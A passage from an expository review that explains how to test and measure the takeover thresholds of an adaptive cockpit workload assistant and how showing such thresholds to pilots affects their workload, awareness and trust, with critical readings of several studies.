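The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of this size. With these values, the tester needs about 232 runs in total.

The number of trials needed depends heavily on the score chosen for the test. At a score of 75, both versions nearly always take over (95 and 91 percent of the time), and the same test needs about 476 trials per version. The size of the shift matters even more, since halving it roughly quadruples the trials needed. At the more realistic learning rate of 0.01, detecting the shift from one refusal would take about 1.2 million trials per version, which is too many to be practical. An engineer would have to compute the effect from the training program or compare the stored parameters instead.

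### When the system learns during the test

These calculations assume that each version stays the same throughout. If the assistant learns after every flight, the tester should save a copy, switch off the copy's learning and test it. The result describes the assistant at the moment of saving, and the live system may already have changed.

If the tester can observe only the live system, additional trials eventually stop helping, because the rule has changed since the older ones. Suppose the threshold rises steadily by 0.02 points per trial, and the tester estimates it from the latest $n$ trials as if it were constant. Chance error falls as $10/\sqrt n$, but the estimate lags behind the true value by $0.01n$ points. The combined error is smallest at about 80 trials, where it is typically 1.4 points. A model that includes the drift could do better if the drift is steady. The tester should also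 try the scores in random order. If they work from low scores to high ones while the threshold is rising, the curve will mix the effects of score and time.

The test can itself cause learning that shifts the threshold. Suppose the assistant learns from refusals at a rate of 0.01, and the test pilot refuses every takeover at a score of 62. After 116 trials, the threshold will have risen by about 1.8 points, roughly half the shift the test was designed to detect.

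Stored refusals can distort even a short test of a sharp switch. If the limit starts at 60, each refusal raises it by five points, and the pilot refuses every takeover, the seven-step bisection places the threshold between 68.0 and 68.8. By the end of the test, the limit is 70. The tester can prevent this distortion by clearing the stored refusals before each probe, or by accepting every takeover if acceptance leaves the limit unchanged.

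### Testing upwards and downwards

A single search can find a threshold that doesn't exist if the assistant takes over above 60 but hands back only below 40, to avoid rapid switching. Suppose the pilot starts with the task and the tester runs the bisection without resetting anything between probes. At 50 the pilot keeps the task, and at 75 the assistant takes it. Every later probe is above 40, so the assistant never gives it back, and the search closes in on a value between 50.0 and 50.8.

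The tester needs two searches, one in which the pilot has the task before every probe and one in which the assistant does. The first gives a threshold of 60 and the second gives 40. If the tester can't reset who has the task between probes, they can raise the score slowly until the assistant takes over and then lower it until the pilot gets the task back.

A delay can look like a pair of thresholds in such a sweep. Suppose the assistant has a single threshold of 60 but compares it with the average score over the past ten seconds. If the tester changes the score by one point per second, the average lags by five points, and the switches appear at 65 on the way up and 55 on the way down. To tell the two explanations apart, the tester can repeat the sweep at half the speed. The gap shrinks from ten points to five if a delay caused it and stays the same if there are two thresholds.

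### Boundaries in several variables

A threshold often depends on other conditions. Suppose the assistant also considers how many feet the aircraft has strayed from its assigned altitude, $d$, and takes over when $0.2w+0.02d$ exceeds 12. The threshold for the workload score is then:

$$w=60-0.1d$$

A tester in smooth air, with no altitude deviation, measures a threshold of 60. A colleague who tests in turbulence, with a deviation of 100 feet, measures 50. They might conclude that the assistant has learned to intervene earlier, though its rule is the same in both tests. A reported threshold of 60 is correct only if the report also gives the altitude deviation, the phase of flight and anything else the assistant takes into account.

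With two variables, the tester can run a bisection at each of ten altitude deviations and draw the boundary from 70 runs. With five variables besides the score and ten values of each, the same approach takes 700,000 runs. An alternative called level-set estimation needs fewer runs. *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions* (Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues, 2026) defines it as classifying whether an unknown function exceeds a given level at each input. For the assistant, the function is the takeover probability and the level is one half.

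Most methods fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $u(x)$ for every situation $x$, including untried ones. According to the short history in *Multi-Objective Coverage via Constraint Active Search* (2026), the earliest approach was the "straddle" heuristic. It picks the situation with the highest value of:

$$1.96\,u(x)-|\mu(x)-0.5|$$

Suppose the model predicts a takeover probability of 0.52 in one situation, with an uncertainty of 0.02, and 0.40 in another, with an uncertainty of 0.15. The heuristic gives them values of 0.02 and 0.19, so it selects the second, even though the first prediction is closer to one half. It would not select a situation with a prediction of 0.90 and an uncertainty of 0.15, because that one is probably not near the boundary.

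Later methods use confidence intervals. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) describes a method that classifies a point once its interval lies entirely above or below the level, and probes the undecided points next. The paper notes that this approach suits quantities that vary continuously. A noisy assistant's takeover probability varies continuously, but under a sharp rule the probability jumps from 0 to 1, and a smooth model will blur the jump. If the tester can read the assistant's internal score, such as $0.2w+0.02d-12$, they can model the score instead and look for where it crosses zero.

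Even these methods struggle with many variables. Ngo and colleagues therefore focus on regions near the boundary and refine them, using one criterion to choose probes across the whole space and another to choose them locally. They report that this takes fewer samples than existing methods on synthetic and real problems. *An $(\epsilon,\delta)$-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (2025) addresses when to stop probing.

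### Reading cut-points from decision trees

A tester who has only a log can fit a decision tree to it and read the threshold from the tree's cut-point, the value at which a branch divides. This is less precise than probing because the tester can't choose the cases. If logged scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the tester needs about 149 for a 95 percent chance that at least one lies within a point of a sharp threshold. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) uses similar reasoning to calculate how many cases a surrogate tree needs for a stable cut-point.

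*When does Subagging Work?* (2024) shows that a tree's cut-point can fall further from its ideal place as noise increases and closer to it as cases accumulate. Trees also tend to avoid cutting near the ends of a range, so they may misplace a threshold of 97. *Confidence sets for split points in decision trees* (2007) deals with cut-points whose error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary average.

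The retraining example in *ReasonX* shows the risk of reading too much into a shifted cut-point. Its trees use census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The tree representing the model before retraining splits capital gains at 5,095.5 and 7,055.5, and the tree for the retrained model splits them at 5,119 and 7,073.5. *ReasonX* interprets the difference as a change in the model over time.

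However, the data contain no such change. All 48,842 records in *Adult* (Becker and Kohavi, 1996) come from the 1994 census database, and *ReasonX* only simulates the passage of time by splitting them. Its main text mentions two datasets of the same size, but its notes on the experiment describe one dataset divided twice into training and test records, with the cases to explain taken from records that were in both test sets. The notes are probably right, because separate halves would have no records in common. If both divisions were random and used the paper's usual ratio of 7 to 3, about 70 percent of the records used to train each tree were also used to train the other.

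Sampling noise could explain the entire difference on either description. A further clue is that another tree in the paper, trained on a different split for a different example, combines the 7,055.5 of the "before" tree with the 5,119 of the "after" tree.

The cut-points probably shift because this type of tree places a cut halfway between two neighbouring values in its training set, and capital gains has few distinct values (the data repository OpenML lists only 123 in its copy of the data). The values 5,013, 5,060 and 5,178 are neighbours in the full data, and the cut between the last two falls at 5,119. If no record with 5,060 ends up in the training set, the cut moves to 5,095.5, halfway between 5,013 and 5,178. A missing 7,262 would explain the other shift in the same way. No one in the dataset has capital gains between the old and new cut-points, so these shifts don't change the prediction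 for any of its records.

An engineer can check for this kind of noise before concluding that the assistant has learned a new threshold. They fit a tree to each of many random subsets of Monday's log and see how much the cut-points vary. *Confidence sets for split points in decision trees* uses a related procedure, the subsampling bootstrap, which also corrects for the smaller size of the subsets. If trees fitted to comparable amounts of Monday's data give thresholds from 58 to 66, a cut-point of 63.7 on Friday is no evidence that the assistant's rule has changed.

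## Bringing the system's assumptions into view

A tester who has found the trigger and measured the threshold still doesn't know whether the rule makes sense. "Take over above 60" helps the pilot only if the score tracks workload. If the heart-rate sensor slips and the score stays near 40 for the whole flight, the assistant will never take over. A bisection in the simulator won't detect this fault and will still put the threshold at 60, because the tester enters the scores directly and bypasses the sensor.

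### Five places where an assumption can fail

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, divide one step of an agent's interaction with its surroundings into five parts. The world is in a state $s$, the sensors turn it into an observation $o$, the agent takes an action $a$, the world moves to a new state $s'$, and a reward $r$ follows:

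$$p(s,o,a,s',r)=p(s)\,p(o\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(r\mid s,a,s')$$

The first factor matters separately only at the start of an episode, since each later state follows from the one before. The taxonomy classifies changes, but each part also has a matching assumption, which is that it still works as it did in training. For the workload assistant, these assumptions could fail as follows:

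| Part | What the rule takes for granted | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Pilots begin the flight rested | The airline adds a second flight to each shift, and tired pilots need help at a score of 50 |
| Observation | The score measures workload | The new scoring program reads ten points lower |
| Implementation | The cockpit computer runs the rule as trained | An engineer rounds the parameters to the nearest quarter to save memory, so the slope goes from 0.2 to 0.25 and the threshold from 60 to 48 |
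| Dynamics | A takeover lowers the pilot's workload | On a new aircraft type, watching the assistant takes more effort than holding altitude |
| Reward | A refusal means the help was unwelcome | The airline tells pilots to refuse some takeovers for manual practice |

The reward failure does harm only if the assistant is still learning. The other four can make a frozen rule unsuitable.

Wibowo and colleagues don't count updates to the agent's own parameters as a shift, so of the four explanations for Friday, only the scoring program appears in their taxonomy. The taxonomy also leaves out assumptions that were false from the start. For example, some heart medicines slow the pulse, so the score may never have tracked workload in a pilot who takes one. The rule would then be wrong for that pilot even though nothing had shifted.

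When several parts change at once, their effects can cancel out and hide the change. In the paper's example, an agent starts on the left 70 percent of the time, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left only 30 percent of the time, but someone has mirrored the camera image. The camera still shows "left" 70 percent of the time, so a monitor that checks only the images can't detect the change until the agent moves and the image moves the wrong way. Similarly, a busier week could hide the new scoring program's lower readings.

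The researchers leave open how to tell from the data which part has changed. They also find that an agent robust to one kind of change isn't necessarily robust to another. None of the studies they selected for comparison tested a change in observation or implementation, so a claim that an agent is "robust" may not cover a fault like the one in the scoring program.

### Recording what the system expected

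One way to expose an assumption is to write down what the system expects its action to achieve, then compare this with what happens. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019), the report of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, includes a proposal of this kind by Verena Klös. Cyber-physical systems are systems such as self-driving cars and power grids, in which software controls physical processes. Klös works with rules that state a condition, an action, and an effect that the action should have within a certain time. Each time such a rule changes the system's behaviour, the system stores five things:

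| Entry | Example for the workload assistant |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Score of 65, above the permitted 60 |
| Context | Cruise, turbulence, no stored refusals, pilot has the task |
| Chosen rule | Take over holding altitude |
| Expected effect | Score below 55 within two minutes |
| Actual effect | Score of 63 after two minutes |

An ordinary log would show a takeover at 65, as the rule prescribes. This record also includes the expected effect, so it shows that the takeover didn't help as intended. One of the rule's assumptions may therefore be false, but the record doesn't show which one. For example, watching the assistant may be hard work in turbulence, or vibration may be disturbing the heart-rate sensor. Klös suggests that comparing many records of the same adaptation might reveal its cause, which can be more interesting than its trigger.

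Klös's systems also learn new rules when the old ones prove inaccurate, and a separate record describes each new rule:

| Entry | Example for the workload assistant |
|---|---|
| Original rule | Above 60, take over and expect a score below 55 within two minutes |
| Kind of learning | From observed results |
| Evaluation | Expected effect reached in 88 of 100 takeovers in smooth air, but in 9 of 40 in turbulence |
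| New rule | In turbulence, expect a score below 55 only after five minutes |

If the system learned the rule in a simulation instead, the record includes the simulation model from that time, because the model will keep changing. It also includes the formula that the learning program used to rate possible rules. Together, the two records would let an engineer tell a situational switch from a learned change without running tests. Klös considers the records clear enough for specialists and leaves explanations for other users to future work.

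However, the records contain only what someone chose to include. Suppose the new scoring program is running, and a pilot whose workload would have scored 75 under the old program scores 65. The assistant takes over, and two minutes later the score is 52. The record lists the expected effect as achieved, but on the old scale the score would have been 62 and the takeover would have counted as a failure. The context lists the score but not the version of the program that computed it, so nothing in the record looks wrong.

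A pilot who would once have scored 65 now scores 55. The assistant doesn't act, so it has no adaptation to record. An engineer could add the program version to the context and make the assistant store a record every minute, but only after realising that the scoring program might matter.

Israelsen and Ahmed (2024) argue in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* that designers will generally struggle to capture and validate every assumption in a complex system because there can be so many. They propose that an agent should also assess its own model of the decision and report how confident it is that it can do the task. This doesn't require a complete list of assumptions, but the agent may be overconfident if its model leaves out something important, such as the possibility of a faulty sensor.

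### Checking assumptions during operation

A system can also check its assumptions continuously. Gautam, Whiting and colleagues (2022) introduced assumption-alignment tracking in *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits*. Designers list the assumptions a robot's algorithms rely on and write small programs, called checkers, to test whether each one holds. Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023) developed the method further in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* and tested it on two simulated robots and a real one.

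One of the simulated robots must drive to its charger within a time limit, guided by an overhead camera. Its assumption checkers test, for example, whether the camera picture has little noise, whether the robot drives straight and whether a path to the charger exists. Two more checkers measure progress from the robot's average speed and the share of the distance it has covered.

To turn these readings into a forecast, the program searches earlier runs for the moments with the most similar readings. It knows how long each of those runs still took and how long the robot's planner had expected it to take. The ratio of the two is $\eta$. If $t$ seconds have passed and the planner expects the rest to take $C$ seconds, the forecast for the whole task is:

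$$\hat T=t+C\,\eta$$

Suppose 60 seconds have passed, the planner expects another 100, and the limit is 220. The three most similar moments have ratios of 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0, so they predict total times of 180, 210 and 260 seconds. The program gives closer matches more weight, here 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first two predictions are within the limit, so the estimated probability of success is the sum of their weights, 0.8.

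By halfway through the permitted time, the forecasts distinguished successful runs from failures well in all three tests. They did this far earlier with the charger robot and the real robot. The charger robot also took longer when the checkers detected more violations, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89 in the four mazes.

These results are encouraging, but the tests somewhat favoured the method. The researchers made the charger robot's task harder by varying camera noise, camera distortion, speed and sideways drift, and the robot had a checker for each of these. The runs therefore mostly show that the method can forecast the effects of problems its designers anticipated.

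The researchers also changed conditions partway through some runs, and three of these runs show how the method can fail:

- **No checker.** In a maze where extra walls appeared at step 15, a checker detected the change at step 16, but the forecast based on assumptions fell for only two steps. The robot began to hit walls often after step 29. Nobody had written an assumption checker for this, so the forecast didn't respond until step 36.
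- **A faulty checker.** The real robot had to arrange blocks on a table, and a person moved each block as the robot reached for it. The checker that should have detected moving objects didn't work properly, so the forecast based on assumptions predicted success.
- **No similar experience.** The researchers damaged the charger robot's steering at least twice as badly as in any training run, and it drove in circles. The checkers detected the problem, but the forecast stayed optimistic for a long time.

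The progress checkers made up for the first two failures. A forecast that used them predicted that the block task would fail within 30 to 40 seconds. But they respond slowly when conditions change suddenly, because they depend on how the run has gone so far. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend using both types. This didn't solve the steering problem, where every forecast was slow to fall.

Tracking assumptions also takes a lot of work. The charger robot's own algorithms needed about 1,100 lines of code, and the tracking needed more than 2,700. Smaller sets of checkers often did nearly as well. In the charger test, checking only the sensors balanced effort and accuracy well, though the best set will probably differ from system to system. For the workload assistant, one line of code comparing the displayed score with the score the assistant receives would have exposed Wednesday's change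 at once, but an engineer would write that line only after realising that the two scores could differ.

In later work, Cao (2023) used a second model to judge whether the first model's forecast was right, and reports that the second model could do this well even when the first was much worse at separating success from failure.

Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2024), in *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, turned the checks into written explanations. For a simulated robot arranging blocks, the explanations listed the assumptions that didn't hold, the robot's probability of success, and what that probability would be if one of them did hold. At one point the probability was about 5 percent, but would have been 75 percent if the robot had been able to grip the blocks it needed. A few seconds later, the probability rose to 75 percent.

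A what-if figure like this is closer to what a pilot needs than a bare list of violations, but it comes from changing an input to the forecasting model, and the model could be wrong about what would happen if the blocks actually became grippable. The researchers tested it on only 19 runs and did not test the explanations on users. The printed examples are also confusing. According to the paper, the probability rose because the gripping assumption now held, but both explanations list the same five assumptions as violated, including that one.

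### Explaining the difference between two models

A checker compares the system's assumptions with the world. Model reconciliation compares them with what a person believes. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) starts from a situation in which a plan is the best one according to the system's model of the task, but not according to the person's. The explanation is the smallest set of corrections $\mathcal E$ to the person's model $M_H$ that makes the system's plan $\pi^*$ the best one there too:

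$$\text{cost}(\pi^*,M_H+\mathcal E)\le\text{cost}(\pi,M_H+\mathcal E)\quad\text{for every plan }\pi$$

The paper's example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arms and crouch before it moves. A person who doesn't know this may wonder why the robot doesn't drive off right away. The explanation would be that the robot can move only in that position, and would leave out everything else the person doesn't know about it.

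Suppose the pilot believes that the assistant takes over above 60, but doesn't know that the approach is an exception, that each stored refusal raises the limit by five points, or that the assistant hands the task back only below 40. On Friday's approach, with no stored refusals, the first fact is enough to explain why the assistant left the task alone at 65. An explanation can give the pilot that fact in one sentence and omit the rest of the rule, but the other two facts may still surprise the pilot the following week.

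*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on this approach, describes finding an explanation as a search through the models that the person could end up with. Each missing fact doubles the number of combinations, so three facts give eight and twenty give about a million. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) notes that the system can also avoid the need for an explanation by choosing a plan that the person expects. For the assistant, that would mean taking over during the approach because the pilot expects it to, which might defeat the purpose of the exception.

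The method suits learned changes too, because it uses the person's prior understanding as the benchmark, as the National Academies committee suggested.

But the system first needs a model of what the person believes. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) points out that earlier approaches assumed the system already had this model. It instead proposes a dialogue in which the system offers an explanation and infers the person's model from their response. Both the person's model and the system's own have to be logic programs, which are sets of explicit rules and facts. A neural network's policy is not a logic program, so an engineer would first have to approximate it with one.

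Reconciliation moves the person's model towards the system's, even where the person is right. If the pilot knows that the sensor has slipped and the assistant treats the score as accurate, the pilot doesn't need correcting. The explanation can still be useful if it states the assumption. If the scoring program was at fault on Friday, for example, the explanation would be "the workload score is 55", and a pilot who sees 65 on the display would know that something is wrong with the score.

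There is some evidence that people find these explanations helpful. The 2018 paper examined the approach in a mock search-and-rescue task with a person and a robot. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) reports that people who were shown planning problems on maps in studies understood the explanations and thought them necessary. These problems came from classical planning, where the system's model is explicit, so it's uncertain how far the results apply to learned rules.

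### Stating allowed changes in advance

The methods above reveal assumptions once a system is built or running. Some regulators also let developers state in advance how a system may change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls such a statement for a medical device a predetermined change control plan. According to an FDA presentation, a 2022 spending bill added section 515C to the law on medical devices. Under this section, a manufacturer with an approved plan doesn't need to file a supplemental application for changes that follow it. The section covers all devices, not only those that use AI, and submitting a plan is optional.

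FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives guidance for devices with AI, and FDA reissued it in August 2025. It recommends that a plan have three parts. Suppose a bedside monitor alerts a nurse when a patient's risk score exceeds 60:

| Part of the plan | Possible content for the monitor |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retraining may move the alarm limit to any value from 55 to 65 |
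| Modification protocol | Which data to use, how to retrain, and a test in which the new version must detect at least 90 percent of emergencies |
| Impact assessment | A higher limit reduces false alarms but may delay some warnings |

If retraining moves the limit to 63 and the new version passes the test, the manufacturer can release it under the plan. A limit of 68 would fall outside the plan. The plan therefore replaces the vague assumption that retraining won't change the monitor too much with a range that someone can check.

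The manufacturer submits the plan to FDA, however, not to the nurse. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also covers labelling obligations, so manufacturers can't ignore users. But the guidance isn't legally binding, and it doesn't by itself require a manufacturer to show a nurse the old limit, the new limit or the patients for whom the two versions give different results. A nurse who gets no alarm at a score of 62 may not know whether the monitor has a new limit or a fault.

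The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Under Article 43, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the initial assessment don't count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment. Article 13 will require the instructions for use to describe these changes, but the instructions are for the organisation that deploys the system, such as a hospital. Neither article requires anyone to tell a nurse using the system that a change has taken effect or where the threshold now lies.

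## What happens when people are shown triggers and thresholds

If the manufacturer tells the nurse about the new alarm limit, or the workload assistant shows the pilot the line "takeover limit: 70", they may predict the system better, or they may just have one more thing to read when they are busiest. Much of the evidence comes from people controlling simulated military vehicles, with automation whose rule stays the same throughout.

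### The case for showing more

In 2014, Chen and colleagues proposed the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which turns Endsley's three levels of situation awareness into three kinds of information that a system can display. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews research that used the model and describes the levels roughly as follows:

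| Level | Information for the person | Example for the workload assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and plans | "Standby, score 65" |
| 2 | Reasoning and constraints | "Takes over above 60, except on approach" |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes and their uncertainty | "No takeover expected before touchdown" |

Triggers and thresholds are level 2 information. A display that also shows how fast the score is approaching the threshold would help with level 3.

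*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) tested the levels on people who directed unmanned vehicles through a computer. For each mission, a program recommended a best plan and a second choice, and the participant had to notice when the second was better. Every participant used three versions of the display. One showed the basic plan, another added the reasoning, and the fullest also included projected outcomes and their uncertainty.

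According to the study results quoted in the National Academies report, adding the reasoning raised correct acceptance of the program's first choice by 11 percent and correct rejection by 12 percent. Adding projections and uncertainty raised correct rejection by another 14 percent, but correct acceptance by only 2 percent, which did not count as an increase in the study. The extra information therefore mostly helped people to recognise bad advice. It didn't slow them down or raise the workload they reported.

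The 2018 review also describes a replication by Stowers and colleagues that separated uncertainty from the other projections. People again performed best with the most information and reported no extra workload, but this time they took longer to respond. In a third experiment, participants watched for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for soldiers. Projections helped them understand the robot's reasons and predict what it would do, but adding uncertainty information did not help further.

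These results fit the wider literature. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues that found a large benefit of transparency for accuracy and a medium one for speed. People also depended more on the automation, which helps only when the automation is right.

More detail can also undo a benefit. In another experiment from the 2018 review, participants guided a convoy while a program called RoboLeader suggested route changes. When the program gave a reason, such as "dense fog ahead", people were less likely to accept its suggestions uncritically and chose better routes. When it also gave the age of the information ("1 hour"), their results fell back to about the same level as with no reason. The review suggests that people found the time ambiguous. In a follow-up where participants had information about both routes,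 reasons seemed to hurt people who were prone to complacency more than they helped anyone else.

In the planning and convoy experiments, the person had to accept or reject advice, so knowing the reason for it was directly useful. The workload assistant takes over the task instead of giving advice, so a pilot who sees why it did so may have nothing to decide.

### An Army test with thresholds on the display

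*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), a US Army report completed in November 2025, describes a test of a system much closer to the workload assistant. The participants were 24 Army aviators with an average of about 2,590 flight hours. In a desktop simulation, each aviator had to respond to warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a drifting circle on target and manage fuel at the same time. Automation could take over any of the four tasks when workload rose above one threshold, and hand a task back when workload fell below a second, lower threshold.

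In half of the sessions, Vogl and colleagues gave the aviators a panel that displayed the recent workload, both thresholds and some settings for changing how the automation made its decisions. In the other half, the aviators had only a row of switches, one for each task. The researchers separately varied how tasks passed between person and machine. In voluntary handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest a transfer and the aviator decided whether to make it. In forced handoffs, the automation made the transfer and the aviator couldn't override it.

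Each aviator worked for ten minutes under each of the four combinations. The simulation froze at intervals to ask about the current situation. The researchers also collected questionnaires, heart and eye measurements, and task scores. They report these overall effects:

| Outcome | Effect of the panel | Effect of voluntary handoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Higher (η² = 0.35, p = 0.002) | No clear effect (η² = 0.07, p = 0.205) |
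| Situation awareness | Lower (η² = 0.29, p = 0.005) | Higher (η² = 0.58, p < 0.001) |
| Trust | No clear effect (η² = 0.11, p = 0.098) | Higher (η² = 0.34, p = 0.002) |

η² is roughly the share of the variation in an outcome that is associated with the factor, after removing stable differences between people. The clear effects are all large by the usual standards. The panel's effects on workload and situation awareness also depended on who controlled the handoffs (interaction η² = 0.29 and 0.24, respectively).

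Vogl and colleagues conclude that voluntary handoffs without the panel worked best. They recommend hiding such information by default during demanding operations and showing it in training, in quieter phases or on request. The earlier studies would suggest nearly the opposite.

### Problems with the Army result

The averages in the same report don't fit this conclusion well. Vogl and colleagues reversed the sign of some scores so that a larger number would always mean more workload. Undoing the reversal gives these averages:

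| Measure | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Score for the warning lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Workload rating after the session (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Comprehension questions | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection questions | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

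Only two of the ten workload measures, the first two in this table, differed significantly with the panel. Vogl and colleagues say the panel made both worse, but the averages show that both were better with it. They may have read the reversed scores as if higher still meant better, or the table may contain a mistake. The aviators' own workload ratings, during and after the sessions, did not differ significantly with the panel.

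The overall tests don't resolve this. The researchers reduced the ten measures to seven statistical components. The form of the test implies that they then used a single combined score, but they don't explain how they calculated it. The sign of each component is arbitrary, so a reader can't check whether a higher combined score meant more workload.

The projection result has a similar problem. The report says that the panel lowered projection, yet the projection scores are much higher with the panel. Numerical answers, such as the seconds until the next workload prompt, were scored by their distance from the truth, so a higher score might mean a larger error. But the report also says that higher scores always mean better awareness and that no scores in this group needed reversing.

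The comprehension result is more consistent. Scores were lower with the panel, and the drop was larger with forced handoffs (from 0.70 to 0.57) than with voluntary ones (from 0.85 to 0.82). Aviators who could not act on the thresholds may have given them attention and gained little from it.

Voluntary handoffs had a large benefit for comprehension, but part of it may be due to memory, because one question was about which tasks had been automated in the previous round. Aviators who had pressed the switch themselves had an advantage on that question. Voluntary handoffs were also associated with slightly lower average scores on the perception questions (0.56 against 0.64).

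The trust result depends mostly on where the aviators looked, because their answers to the trust questionnaire did not differ significantly. While the fuel task was automated, they spent about 13 percent of their viewing time on it after voluntary handoffs and 26 percent after forced ones. Vogl and colleagues interpret the extra looking as distrust, but it could also be a sensible way to check what changed after a forced handoff.

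Even if the panel raised workload, the Army experiment can't show that the thresholds were responsible, because the panel also had a workload graph and adjustable settings. Separating the effect of the thresholds from that of the settings would require another condition, in which the panel shows the thresholds but has no settings. *Deciphering automation transparency* raises a similar problem with earlier studies that favour transparency, because they combined extra information with recommendations.

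The simulation looked up the workload figure in a model of 192 combinations of task demands instead of measuring the aviator, so two aviators facing the same demands would see the same figure even if one was struggling. They could also see most of those demands on the screen. A pilot might learn something new from a real physiological score, though it would be noisier.

Finally, the automation did not learn, and every aviator had practised with the panel before the test, so in the sessions without the panel they could still remember how the rule worked. The suggestions in the voluntary sessions also revealed when workload had crossed a threshold, because the switch changed colour at that point. The combination that Vogl and colleagues prefer therefore hides the numbers but still shows when the trigger occurs, so it does not support hiding the switch itself.

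### Letting people ask for the information

Showing thresholds on request may be a reasonable compromise, since a busy pilot could ignore them. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people do better when they choose how much to see. Students chose which of two unmanned vehicles should carry out a mission, with advice from a program that was right 80 percent of the time. The low-transparency display showed how much weight the program gave to travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. The high-transparency display also showed how the program had scored each vehicle, so that students could spot a missing or miscalculated factor.

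Each student completed 50 missions with low transparency, 50 with high transparency and 50 with a choice between them. In the first experiment, they had to choose before each mission. In the second, they started with the simpler display and could click for more.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 73 | 88 |
| Missions on which they chose high transparency | 39% | 43% |
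| Students who never chose it | 12 | 21 |
| Students who always chose it | 4 | 12 |

Students were no more accurate when they could choose the display than when either display was fixed. In the first experiment, they also reported more workload after the missions with a choice, although that part of the session was half as long as the part with a fixed display.

This is a weak test of whether it helps to let students choose when to see the fuller display, because the display didn't improve overall accuracy even when it was always there. In the first experiment, it raised the share of correct advice that students accepted from 88 to 92 percent, but it also made them more inclined to agree with the program in general, which would tend to make them accept more wrong advice too. If the information didn't help students tell correct advice from wrong advice, letting them choose when to see it was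 unlikely to help.

When Tatasciore and colleagues combined the data from their work with this task to date, a fixed high-transparency display improved accuracy, sped up decisions, lowered perceived workload and increased trust. They suggest that mixing the displays between missions, or previewing each mission, may have weakened the benefit in the first experiment. But accuracy still did not improve in the second experiment, which had neither feature.

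The results may differ from the Army's advice because the tasks were different. Students handled one mission at a time, with up to 24 or 30 seconds for each, and the researchers deliberately kept the fuller display free of clutter and delay. The aviators had four tasks at once, so even a display that added little work for the students could have been a burden. Neither study tested a threshold panel that appears on request, so the Army's recommendation goes beyond its own evidence.

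An earlier study that Tatasciore and colleagues describe gives some support for letting people request information. People who could ask for it did so on 68 percent of trials. They decided faster, with similar accuracy, and reported more trust than people who had to step through all of the information in a fixed order. The study's design favoured requests, though, because the other group had to look at everything.

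Letting people request explanations also seems a poor way to tell them about learned changes. In Tatasciore and colleagues' first experiment, students asked for more information on missions they expected to be harder, with an average difficulty rating of 5.5 out of 10 compared with 3.9 for the rest. But a new threshold doesn't make a flight look harder. A score of 65 in cruise looks the same before and after the change, so the pilot has no reason to ask. In the second experiment, almost a quarter of the students never asked at all. A request button may be fine for explaining a single decision, but a changed threshold probably needs an automatic notice.

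People don't always make good choices about the automation itself, either. In *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019), operators performed better when researchers assigned their level of automation than when they could choose from four levels. Despite the apparent conflict, this result and the Army's support for voluntary handoffs could both be right, because approving one proposed transfer is a much smaller decision than choosing how much automation to use.

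### Whether some triggers work better

What a pilot needs to see also depends on the trigger. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual control. Effects are in Hedges' $g$, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Benefit of adaptive automation | 95% confidence interval |
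|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Not given |

Johnson reports the strongest gains for triggers based on the operator's state, such as a workload score, and smaller gains for triggers based on events. Triggers based on performance had the smallest and least consistent benefits. One explanation is that operators worry about losing a task whenever they make a small mistake, which adds to the strain the automation is meant to relieve.

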